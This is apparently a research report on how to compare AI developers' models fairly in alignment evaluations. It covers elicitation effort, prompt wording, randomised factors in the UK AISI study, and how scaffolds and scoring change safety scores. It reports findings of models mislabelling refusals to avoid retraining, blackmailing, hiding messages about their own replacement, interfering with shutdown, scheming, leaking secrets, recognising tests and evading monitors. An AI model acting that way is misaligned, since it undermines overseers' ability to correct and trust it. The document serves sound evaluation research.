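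A third scenario shows how one revision can change which model looks worst. In it, an assistant at an AI company believes that its employer is misreporting a safety result. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the most striking transcript. Early versions, in which a human colleague took a more active part, led that model to disclose confidential information relatively often. The researchers then revised the scenario, working more with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the final version, Opus 4.5 disclosed nothing in 20 runs, and Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, at 3 in 20. The final chart doesn't show that the scenario existed because of Opus 4.5.

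Comparing conditions within one model largely avoids the problem. In a further experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt said that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 11% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1%. The researchers had picked refusals over causes that Claude models tend to care about and had not looked equally hard for causes that might move the other companies' models, so the gap between companies means little. But when they reversed the stated consequence and kept the same transcripts, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 17%. The choice of transcripts can't explain that drop.

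The labelling experiment also shows that the token limit matters, as well as the wording. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 50% of cases, and many of its other attempts ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. When the researchers raised the limit to 32,000, the rate of wrong labels rose to 74%. A study that gave every model the lower limit would have made Opus 4.8 look better than it was, even though the settings were identical.

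### Evaluation awareness as a difference between models

In 12 of its 20 runs of the research-agent scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be an evaluation. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5 runs, and each non-Gemini model in at most 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro also behaved worst, whereas in the 2025 blackmail study Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it stated that it was being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have treated the scenario as fiction and played a dramatic part, in which case its 11 covert runs would overstate what it would do in a real laboratory.

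The comparison within Gemini 3.1 Pro is weak evidence either way, as Lynch and colleagues say. The model acted covertly in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion (58%) and in 4 of the 8 where it did not (50%). With so few runs, a rough 95% interval for the difference extends from 36 points lower when it voiced suspicion to 53 points higher.

Comparing only the runs in which models voiced no suspicion is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 4 of its 8 such runs, while the ten models with no covert runs had at least 177 such runs between them. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain the gap. Unvoiced suspicion could, but researchers can't measure it equally well in every model. The reasoning that Lynch and colleagues quote is a summary supplied through the API. If one company's summaries include remarks about being tested and another's omit them, the first company's model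 will seem more suspicious even when both models recognise the test equally often.

Tuning a scenario until one model stops remarking that it looks artificial makes this worse, because the result may convince only that model. A cross-developer study should therefore run every model on both a plain and a more realistic version of a scenario. If two models differ by 30 points in both versions, suspicion is a less likely cause than if the gap disappears in the realistic one. Developers can also suppress a model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a more recent experiment that Lynch and colleagues mention, suppressing it raised the model's blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%.

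### What differed when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models. They published separate reports on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models, and both warned readers against precise comparisons.

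| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's extended reasoning | Off in the automated audits | On by default, with some extra runs without it |
| Tools | A text-only scaffold built for Claude in the audits | No web browsing in the factual tests |
| Hidden reasoning | No access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and none kept between turns | Testers could read and quote Claude's reasoning |
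| Safeguards outside the model | OpenAI relaxed some | Anthropic relaxed some |
| Origin of the scenarios | Some built around Claude's known problems | Many found or built on OpenAI's models |

The first row means that the two reports mostly describe different configurations of the same Claude models. It isn't obvious which configuration is safer. In OpenAI's scheming tests, which covered lying, deliberate underperformance and cheating on tasks, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it. In a test where users tried to talk a maths tutor into giving away answers, Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better than Opus 4 with it. A company that picks one setting for a rival's model could unintentionally make the model look better or worse.

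Anthropic's scaffold put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage by having them write tool requests into the conversation as specially marked text, instead of using the mechanism that OpenAI's API provides. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by claiming to use a tool and then stopping before they had done so. Bowman and colleagues attribute these errors almost entirely to their own set-up. They doubt that the problem changed their findings on misuse or flattery much, but it complicates the results from scenarios that depend heavily on tools.

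Such errors, which make a rival's model look weak in a test of ability, can make it look safe in a test of misbehaviour. Anthropic also measured how well models could complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's. This test did use each company's own tool mechanism, but the software discarded the models' hidden reasoning after every turn, which could have hurt o3 and o4-mini most because they reason at every step. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how capable the models were under these conditions. The low success rates of OpenAI's models are therefore poor evidence that they would be harmless with better software.

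OpenAI tried to treat all the models alike, which caused a different problem. Its models accept a *developer message*, a separate channel for instructions from whoever builds a product. Claude models have no equivalent, so OpenAI left it out of the maths-tutor comparison. With the developer message included, GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75 and o3 above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect score. Leaving it out brought the test conditions closer to identical, but the published comparison then described OpenAI's models without a protection that a real tutoring company would probably use.

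Both companies tested models through APIs and also switched off some of the external filters that would have interfered. The results therefore describe the models more than the products customers use, and they would be hard to compare if one company had relaxed its safeguards more than the other.

Elicitation was also unequal because each developer was more familiar with its own models. Anthropic included its blackmail and leaking scenarios but had to modify them for o3 and o4-mini, and it said these models' blackmail rates, 9% and 1% respectively, were not directly comparable with the other models' results. It left out o3-pro because Anthropic's tools did not work well with the API that model needed. OpenAI replayed conversations in which human testers had got OpenAI's own models to break their instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did even better than o3 on these, which OpenAI says it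 expected because the testers had been looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's scheming tests are harder to interpret. Researchers built almost all of the 13 scenarios to make OpenAI's smaller reasoning models fail, especially o3-mini, and ran each one 100 times per model. There was almost no difference between the two companies' models. If tuning on o3-mini also raised the rates of its close relatives o3 and o4-mini, equal scores would mean that Claude models were more prone to scheming than they looked. Otherwise, the scores can be compared directly. Determining which is right would require scenarios developed on Claude with similar effort.

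Bowman and colleagues recommend treating their blackmail and leaking results as proof that every model will do such things given certain prompts, not as a measure of which model is worse. That seems right for much of the exchange, because researchers can show that a failure occurs in each model without testing them all equally hard, but they can't then conclude that one company's models fail less often.

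### Three standards of fairness

Researchers who want to compare companies can use the same prompt for every model, put the same effort into eliciting the failure from each, or elicit it as well as they can from each. These approaches measure different things, so researchers should choose one before the study starts.

**Identical prompts** measure how models differ in the same situation. They suit a claim about prevalence when they come from real work, or from a rule that favours no model. Tests that use them are also cheap and easy for others to repeat. They fail when someone developed the prompts on one of the models, as in the simple case of A and B, and they can fail because the same text suits some models better than others. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies commonly tune the prompt for whichever model they use, whereas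 most test frameworks give every model the same one. It compares the two approaches on academic and industry tests and concludes that untuned prompts can mislead. Its evidence concerns performance, but a firm that tunes its prompts for performance also runs its assistant under instructions that no safety test with a single fixed prompt has covered.

**Equal search effort** measures how easily someone can find a failure. Researchers give each model the same number of wordings, runs and working hours, then report the highest failure rate they found for each, measured on fresh runs. In the simple case, A and B would both have a rate of about 38%. These rates show which model is easier to break, but they are poor estimates of how often either fails in ordinary use.

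It is hard to decide what counts as equal elicitation. Twenty attempts by people who have worked with Claude for years test Claude more thoroughly than the same number test Gemini. Automating the search helps only partly, since the model running it may also be better at finding failures in one family of models. Anthropic used something close to an automated search in the 2025 exchange, when it had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate each of the six models 50 times, free to change tactics when one failed. OpenAI's models again seemed somewhat more likely to help with misuse, but o3, which had matched or beaten the Claude models in many of Anthropic's other tests, no longer had an advantage. The two kinds of test differed in other ways too, so the freer search may not be why o3's advantage disappeared.

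**Best effort for each model** measures the worst that a determined person could get from it. This is the natural standard for existence claims, and for dangerous abilities that a criminal might work hard to unlock. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The institute also finds that current techniques often transfer poorly between models, so testers can't develop one best method and use it on all of them. Best effort has no natural stopping point, and a model's developer will usually get more out of the model than a rival can. In tests for misbehaviour, a tester who pushes hard enough may also end up more or less telling the model to misbehave, and almost any model might then do so.

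The best compromise for comparing developers is probably to develop scenarios on each company's model with the same budget, then run all the scenarios on every model. In the simple case, A and B would each fail in 38% of runs on the wording developed on that model and 20% on the wording developed on the other. Both would average 29%, so they would correctly appear equal. With three or more companies, researchers can also compare two models using only scenarios developed on a third company's model. Neither model is then at a disadvantage, unless one resembles the third model more closely and so shares more of its weaknesses.

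Lynch and colleagues end by calling for fixed, shared scenarios that favour no model family or developer. Pooling scenarios developed on every company's models would be one way to build them. NAAIMES advises testers to use 70 to 80% of the test items for tuning, as a starting point, and to report results only on the rest, which prevents them from fitting their prompts too closely to particular items. Holding items back would not be enough, though, because prompts tuned on Claude alone would still suit Claude better on the remaining items.

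### Recording the effort

Readers can allow for unequal effort only if researchers report it, and current reports often omit much simpler facts. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template, the limit on output length or whether the model used reasoning. Where outsiders and a model's own developer had both reported on the same thing, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields and developers none.

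The *Evaluation Cards* framework covers pilot tests, held-out data, awareness of testing and changes made during a run, but the cards draw only on what evaluators have published. Reuel and colleagues leave decisions made during an evaluation to other records, such as preregistrations. A card could therefore omit how many wordings a team tried on each model.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of the agency's guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that testers design for comparability, resemblance to real use, reasonable cost and good performance from the model. These aims can conflict, as they did when OpenAI left out the developer message. The draft also recommends that testers document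 their settings and qualify their claims, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further on transcripts because many safety failures don't show in a final score.

NAAIMES gives more detail about elicitation. It asks testers to record every change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it and its effect, including the versions they abandoned. Such records would have answered most of the questions about the summer 2026 scenarios. For a study across developers, they should be broken down by model. For each scenario, researchers should report:

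- which models they developed it on, and how many wordings, runs and hours each one received
- the wordings they dropped, with the failure rate of each model they tried them on
- the rule they used to decide when to stop searching

For each model, they should report:

- the snapshot, the company serving it and the dates of the runs
- the reasoning setting, the token limit, and how many runs hit that limit
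- how the model called its tools, and how often those calls went wrong
- which safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them
- how often it voiced suspicion of a test, and whether the researchers could read its full reasoning, a summary or nothing

A single line in such a record, showing that 20 wordings were tried on A and none on B, would be enough to stop a reader from trusting the 18-point gap.

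## Varying the prompt at random: the UK AI Security Institute's 23-model study

Readers can learn from a record of abandoned wordings how hard a team searched, but not how the models would have behaved under wordings that nobody tried. Researchers can estimate that behavior by varying the prompt at random and measuring how the failure rate changes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this in April 2026 with 23 models and more than 600,000 runs.

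### When the wording decides the result

Adding a few words to a prompt can make a failure disappear. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated reports that models had interfered with a shutdown to finish some maths problems. The instructions told the models to do the maths and to comply with the shutdown, but didn't make clear which took priority. When the team stated that the shutdown did, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied in every run. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive.

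Commenters objected that fixing the behavior by changing the prompt doesn't disprove the underlying tendency. A model might still treat staying switched on as useful for its task, and allow shutdown only because it puts an explicit order first. The rewording shows that the original test was weak evidence for a survival drive, though success with one added instruction does little to show that no such drive exists.

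A change of wording is a bigger problem for a cross-developer study when it affects some models more than others. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested how easily a user can talk a small model out of a correct answer. Two of them each wrote six messages pressing the model to accept a false answer, and fixed the wording before seeing any responses. They compared these 12 messages with a standard contradiction, using only questions the model had first answered correctly. On average, the new messages succeeded less often than the standard one, by 13 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For Qwen alone, individual messages ranged from 22 points below the standard one to 8 points above it.

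A study that used only the standard message would have overstated how easily all three models accept a false answer under a typical message, and the overstatement would have been about 16 points larger for DeepSeek's model than for Qwen. However, accepting a false answer is very different from blackmail, and each model's figure is based on only 23 to 37 questions.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found similar unevenness in larger models from six developers. They gave each model tools for looking up sensitive records and tested three endings to the system prompt: no added text, an instruction to check that each action was authorised, and encouragement to use tools freely. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied across the prompts by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive.

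Prompt changes that preserve meaning seem to matter much less. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 questions about what a model would deal with first in an emergency, and found no reliable shift in four models' answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to scoring rules that marked correct answers wrong when they were worded unexpectedly. A team with a limited budget should therefore spend little of it on paraphrases and more on varying the information in the prompt about the model's goals, its permissions and who is watching.

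### Eleven environments and twelve factors

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports the Institute's tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 11 *environments*, which are scenarios with interchangeable parts. The researchers looked for *unsanctioned behaviour*, in which a model acts on its own in a way the people in the scenario would disapprove of. Much of it was mild. In one environment, an assistant fails to send an email that its user asked for. In another, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages hides one recommending that the company stop using the AI. Three environments adapt Anthropic's 2025 stories about a company email agent. GPT-5 judged each run using a written description of the failure in that environment. The researchers had revised these descriptions until GPT-5 rarely made mistakes.

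They then chose 12 features of the situation to vary, which they call *factors*.

| Group | Factor | What changes between runs | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the model a goal | 2 |
| Strategic | Goal conflict | Whether the people in the story want something different | 2 |
| Strategic | Threat | Whether the model faces replacement, a milder threat or none | 3 |
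| Strategic | Oversight | Whether a person will apparently review its actions | 2 |
| Strategic | Efficacy | Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | 2 |
| Strategic | Reasoning privacy | Whether people can supposedly read its reasoning | 8 |
| Non-strategic | Anti-misalignment instruction | Whether the prompt forbids unwanted actions or encourages creativity | 5 |
| Non-strategic | Independence instruction | Whether to act alone or consult people | 5 |
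| Non-strategic | Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task | 6 |
| Non-strategic | Filler | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task | 2 |
| Non-strategic | Date | When the story takes place | 8 |
| Non-strategic | Reasoning tag | The label the model puts around its reasoning | 8 |

The division between strategic and other factors comes from a theory called *instrumental convergence*, which holds that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to preserve itself and gain influence. The strategic factors change what a model with such reasons would gain or risk by misbehaving. The researchers included the other factors for comparison, and they admit that deciding which factors count as strategic is a judgement call.

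The values in the table combine into about 7.4 million versions of a single environment, far too many to test, so the researchers' software drew a value for each factor at random in every run, independently of the other factors. Suppose that 1,000 runs contain a goal conflict and 1,000 do not. Both groups will include roughly the same share of threatened models, of supervised models and of every other condition, so if their failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, the conflict must be the cause. The researchers can then regroup the same 2,000 runs to measure the effect of threat, and again to measure the effect of oversight. Changing one factor at a time from a single starting prompt would have required separate runs for each factor, and would have shown its effect only for prompts similar to that one.

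To see more failures, the researchers had the software draw provocative values more often: 75% of runs had a goal conflict and 89% had a stated goal, while only 15% had an instruction against unwanted or misaligned actions. These frequencies affect the average effects. Political scientists run similar experiments, in which people choose between profiles with randomly varied attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the average effect of one attribute as the change it produces, averaged across combinations of the other attributes and weighted by how often the experiment used each combination. If a goal conflict matters more when the model also has a stated goal, a study that nearly always includes a stated goal will report a larger effect of goal conflict than one that seldom does.

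### From random draws to odds ratios

Järviniemi and colleagues summarised the runs with a *logistic regression*, a formula that turns the settings of a run into a probability of failure:

P(failure) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂) ) )

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the 12 factors in that run. Each *c* is the regression's estimate for one value of a factor, such as "goal conflict present", and a positive *c* means that value makes failure more likely. The baseline *b* sets how likely failure is before the factors' effects are added. When the researchers analysed several models and environments together, they gave each model-environment pair its own baseline. Otherwise, a model that fails often in one environment could make the factors' effects look larger or smaller than they are.

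The formula is easier to read in terms of *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A failure rate of 1% means odds of 1:99. Adding to the sum inside the formula multiplies the odds by a number called the *odds ratio*. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98, and so does going from 33% to 50%, from 1:2 to 1:1. The first change is one percentage point and the second is 17, but they count as effects of the same size in the regression.

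The researchers prefer this scale because equal differences in percentage points can mean very different things. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by 5.2, while a rise from 50% to 54% multiplies them by less than 1.2. But odds ratios are easy to misread. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's plain-language account of the study, explains an odds ratio of 1.5 as roughly a 1.5-fold increase in the failure rate. That approximation works when failures are rare, since a 2% rate would rise to almost 3%, but a 50% rate would rise only to 60%.

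If a model never fails under one value of a factor, ordinary logistic regression can give an infinite estimate of that factor's effect. The researchers used Bayesian logistic regression, which starts from a broad range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. This keeps the estimates finite, but when a model has very few failures, they mostly reflect the starting range. The researchers therefore left six of the 23 models out of their main comparison of strategic and non-strategic factors.

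### Studying changes, and what that gives up

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that a change in a failure rate can help researchers choose between explanations that the rate alone cannot distinguish. A model that resists shutdown in a scenario written to make it do so may have a general tendency to protect itself, or the scenario may be a trap that could have pushed it into almost any behavior. A 40% failure rate fits both explanations. If removing the threat to the model leaves the rate at 40%, self-protection is a poor explanation.

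Low rates raise the same problem. A new model that interferes with shutdown less than its predecessor may care less about survival, or may just have learned to leave other people's procedures alone. The two explanations predict different behavior when a threat doesn't look like a shutdown. Researchers can better distinguish them by testing whether the model interferes more when interference would actually save it.

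Unequal elicitation also distorts relative effects less than it distorts baselines, as in the labelling experiment of summer 2026. The baselines are still as hard to compare between companies as they were in Anthropic's studies.

However, the study can't be used to estimate how often a hospital's or a bank's assistant will misbehave. An odds ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1 failure in a million tasks to 2, which most users would never notice, or a rise from 33% to 50%. The published counts don't provide that estimate either. Failures occurred in 21% of all 628,653 runs, but the researchers had revised the environments to produce failures, favoured provocative settings and ran some pairings more often than others.

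That last choice greatly affects Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate. The model failed in 532 of 8,307 runs, or 6%, but all the failures came from two environments that received two thirds of its runs. Weighting all 11 environments equally would give a rate of about 2%. Neither rate measures how often the model fails in ordinary work.

Measuring that requires realistic tasks. Google DeepMind's *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (May 2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's alignment research code, with opportunities to pursue their own goals. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to be more goal-directed or gave them a hidden goal. This agrees with the Institute's finding that stated goals matter. It also adds some evidence about how often the behaviour occurs without them, though only for one developer's models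 in one kind of work.

### How selecting scenarios can create an effect

The Institute's first versions of the environments typically produced no failures. The researchers had to revise them, in some cases about a dozen times, which exposed the study to *circular analysis*. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers of scientific papers, defines this as using the same data first to choose what to analyse and then to test it. Choosing this way favours results that arose by chance, which researchers then mistake for real effects.

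This could happen with the model in the earlier example, whose failure rate varies from 0% to 40% depending on the wording. Researchers write 20 versions of a story in which a company threatens to replace the model. They keep the version on which the model fails most often, about 38% of the time, and then delete the threat. If the failure rate on the edited story is as unpredictable as on any other version, it will average 20%. The researchers would report that the threat nearly doubled the failure rate, even though it had no effect.

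The usual remedy is to choose with one part of the data and test on another. Here the second part has to include new versions of the text, because rerunning the chosen version would only confirm its 38%.

As precautions, Järviniemi and colleagues judged each revision on randomly drawn configurations of the factors and looked for revisions that raised the average failure rate across them. In the example, the researchers would try every version both with and without the threat. If a version did well by luck, the luck would be about as likely to come from one condition as from the other, so the comparison between the two conditions would stay roughly fair.

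The comparison is fully fair only if both conditions count equally in choosing which revisions to keep. The Institute's more provocative settings came up more often, so they had more influence on that choice. The researchers acknowledge that this could make the rarer settings look safer than they are, but don't consider it a major problem. The imbalance may have slightly exaggerated the benefit of telling a model not to misbehave, since each of the three instructions to that effect appeared in only 5% of runs. The benefit is probably real, because a similar instruction also worked on Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's blackmail study.

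The other precaution was to try the revisions on randomly chosen models, whereas Anthropic had tuned its scenarios on a few named ones. Random choice makes it harder for an environment to end up tailored to a single model, but it doesn't guarantee that each company gets equal attention. Of the 23 models, nine came from OpenAI, eight from Anthropic, and three each from Google and Meta. If every model was equally likely to be chosen, about three quarters of the tuning would have used OpenAI or Anthropic models. A study comparing companies should pick a company at random first and then one of its models.

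*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios, shows what can go wrong without such precautions. The researchers also varied goals, pressure, hints and oversight, but they first ran each candidate scenario with a long-term goal and a light hint, and kept it only if at least one of four models schemed. They later removed the goals and hints, and concluded that goals were the strongest driver of scheming. Some of the drop in scheming would have appeared anyway, because every scenario had been selected for producing scheming with the goal present. The conclusion may well be right, and the Institute's results support it, but the size of the effect is hard to trust.

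### What changed the models' behaviour

The Institute had preregistered three questions, publishing them before it collected the data. The main one was how much of the models' behaviour the strategic factors explain. To answer it, the researchers measured how much better the regression predicted failures with the strategic factors alone (S), with the non-strategic factors alone (N) and with all 12 (T), each compared with a regression that had only baselines. The strategic share is then

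( S + (T − N) ) / 2T

This averages what the strategic factors contribute alone and what they add when the other factors are already included. If S were 60, N 50 and T 100, the share would be 55%.

The strategic share averaged slightly above half, and for most of the 17 models it was between 30% and 70%. The models therefore responded to incentives, but about as much to factors that didn't change the incentives. As UK AISI points out, this near-even split has no special meaning, because a different list of factors could have produced a different split. The effects of individual factors are more useful than the overall split.

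Giving the model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with the company's, multiplied the odds of failure by roughly 1.5, depending on the group of models. Where either factor had a clear effect on a model in a given environment, it made failure more likely 92% of the time. That consistency is better evidence of a shared tendency than a high failure rate in one story, because it doesn't depend on one well-chosen text. Instructions also had large effects, and models failed less when the prompt told them not to do things people would disapprove of, or to consult someone when unsure.

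Threats had less consistent effects, and oversight had weaker ones still. Whether misbehaviour could succeed also made little difference. A model that hides a message to save itself has no reason to do so if the chief executive will hear the news anyway, so this result counts against the idea that models were carefully working towards an outcome. They may have been reacting to whatever stood out in the story. However, the researchers often spent several paragraphs on a goal conflict and were subtler about whether misbehaviour could succeed, so some models may have missed that detail.

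Anthropic's models failed more often when the environment contained more irrelevant material, while Meta's failed less often. Google's hardly changed, and OpenAI's gave mixed results. A study that used only long, cluttered scenarios would therefore make Anthropic look worse relative to Meta than one that used short scenarios, even if every model got the same prompts, and few people would expect the number of unrelated emails to have that effect.

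### Why the study can't rank developers

Järviniemi and colleagues are more confident in their results for individual models than in comparisons between models. In their discussion of limitations, they say that models differ too much in ability, failure rate, training and situational awareness for such comparisons to be conclusive. All 678 of GPT-5's failures came from one environment, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least some of the time in all 11. An estimate of how strongly GPT-5 responds to a goal conflict therefore depends almost entirely on that one environment, and comparing it with Gemini's estimate means comparing reactions to different situations.

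Across the study, more capable models seemed to react more strongly to goal conflict. Much of this trend came from an environment in which a user asks the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked for clarification instead, which counted as a failure. The researchers suggest that the models may have had a harmless reason to ask, since a more contentious email is more worth checking.

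When the researchers left out this environment and three others where the right action was debatable, the effects of goals and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models. The remaining seven environments came from only three basic stories. The more capable half also consisted entirely of Anthropic and OpenAI models, and all three of Meta's were in the bottom quarter, so even a solid trend with ability could have reflected how two companies train their models.

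Models' suspicion that they are being tested complicates the comparison further. Claude Opus 4.5 suspected or stated that it was in a test in 30% of the transcripts the researchers checked. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure ranged from 11% in some environments to 91% in another. Goal conflict made the Claude 4.5 models more likely to voice suspicion. If suspicion also makes them behave better, then adding a conflict raises their failure rate directly but lowers it by increasing suspicion, and the regression measures only the net effect. The researchers considered estimating how suspicion affected behaviour, but they couldn't determine this from their data. They also couldn't read the full reasoning of many other models.

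A study meant to compare developers could fix some of this by drawing one set of random configurations and running every model on all of them. Chance differences between configurations would then cancel out when the models are compared. The study should also estimate each factor's effect separately for each model, because an average across companies would have hidden that filler had opposite effects on different companies' models. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a better regression for this purpose, in which each model has its own sensitivity to a factor and that sensitivity can vary between environments. Thousands of runs in a single environment would then count as one good measurement of a model's sensitivity, whereas the analysis they used could treat them as thousands of separate measurements. They did not use the better regression because it needed many more environments than they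 could build. Fitting all 12 factors into a believable story was already the hardest part of the work, and their 11 environments came from six basic stories.

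## Changing the test format and the scoring: a preregistered six-model study

Järviniemi and colleagues varied the content of the prompts but used one judge and let every model respond freely. Researchers can also vary the answer format and the scoring. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave the same safety questions to models from six developers, using several scaffolds, two answer formats and more than one scoring rule. Switching from multiple choice to open answers shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points, so a model could look much safer or less safe even though it hadn't changed.

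### The same questions in four set-ups

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gringras took 2,617 questions from four *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule:

- BBQ (800 questions) tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes.
- TruthfulQA (817) tests whether it repeats common misconceptions.
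- A set from Anthropic (500) tests for *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 together) test whether it refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that look similar.

The first three are multiple choice, so a fixed rule could compare the chosen option with an answer key. Gemini 3 Flash judged the fourth.

Each model answered every question directly and through three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviewed the answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into smaller ones, answered each in a separate call and combined the results. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Of the 2,696 excluded answers, 2,000 were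 sycophancy answers from the wrong Gemini model, which left Gemini 3 Pro with no sycophancy results.

The share of safe answers, which is 100% minus the failure rate, was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Compared with direct questions, map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The separate calls in map-reduce almost never included the answer options, which probably explains much of the apparent loss of safety for some models. When Gringras added the options to these calls in a smaller test on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of its loss, GPT-5.2 recovered 40% and Llama 4 recovered none. The added text also told the models to consider the options, which may have helped by itself.

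### Multiple choice against open answers

Gringras next compared the formats directly by having every model except Gemini answer the same 220 questions with and without the answer options. Without the options, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ, from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%.

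The table gives the percentage of answers that were not sycophantic. The format comparison used 70 sycophancy questions, and the main study used 500, all multiple choice.

| Model | Format comparison: multiple choice | Format comparison: open | Main study: direct | Main study: map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 | 49.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
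| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 | 11.0 | 29.8 |
| All five | 33.7 | 53.3 | 33.8 | 34.2 |

In the format comparison, GPT-5.2 was 15 points ahead of Opus 4.6 with multiple choice and 15 points behind with open answers. Gringras takes this as a sign that the format can change which model looks best. The evidence for a reversal is weaker than it appears, because with 70 questions, a rough 95% interval around a 15-point lead extends about 16 points either way. Opus 4.6 was ahead by 6.5 points on the main study's 500 multiple-choice questions, so GPT-5.2's lead may be due to which 70 questions were in the smaller set. A safer conclusion is that the size of the gap between two companies' models depends on the format, since removing the answer options raised Opus 4.6's score by 33 points and GPT-5.2's by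 only 3.

Scoring also differed between the two formats. A fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open ones, so a lenient judge could have produced some of the gap. If the models were just as sycophantic in both formats, a judge that wrongly passed about 30% of sycophantic answers would produce the whole 20-point rise. But if the judge were equally lenient towards every model, scores should have risen by about 13 points for GPT-5.2, 17 for Opus 4.6 and 25 for Llama 4. They actually rose by 3, 33 and 14, which fits uniform leniency poorly, though a judge more lenient towards some models than others could still explain the results. To settle this, people who don't know which model wrote each open answer could match it to one of the original options, so that the original answer key could score both formats.

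A blackmail test can likewise ask a model to pick an action from a list or let it act with tools. The small models that Tice and colleagues trained picked from two written options, whereas the models in Anthropic's office stories wrote their own emails. A difference between those results could come partly from the format. Gringras did not test agents in this way, so we can't assume the 5 to 20 points apply to them.

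### When the scoring rule creates the finding

An earlier version of the study used a keyword rule to detect refusals in the XSTest and OR-Bench answers. The rule and the later judge agreed poorly, with a *kappa* of 0.35 across 11,622 answers (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Gringras compared the two methods on five exploratory findings and concluded that the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, the rule detected information leaking from 39.3% of a scaffold's intermediate steps, but the judge found leaks in only 4.4%. A 14-point drop for DeepSeek on borderline requests under the rule was a rise of almost 4 points under the judge. The fifth finding, that map-reduce reduced unnecessary refusals, was similar under both methods, with a fall of 15.3 points under the rule and 13.7 under the judge.

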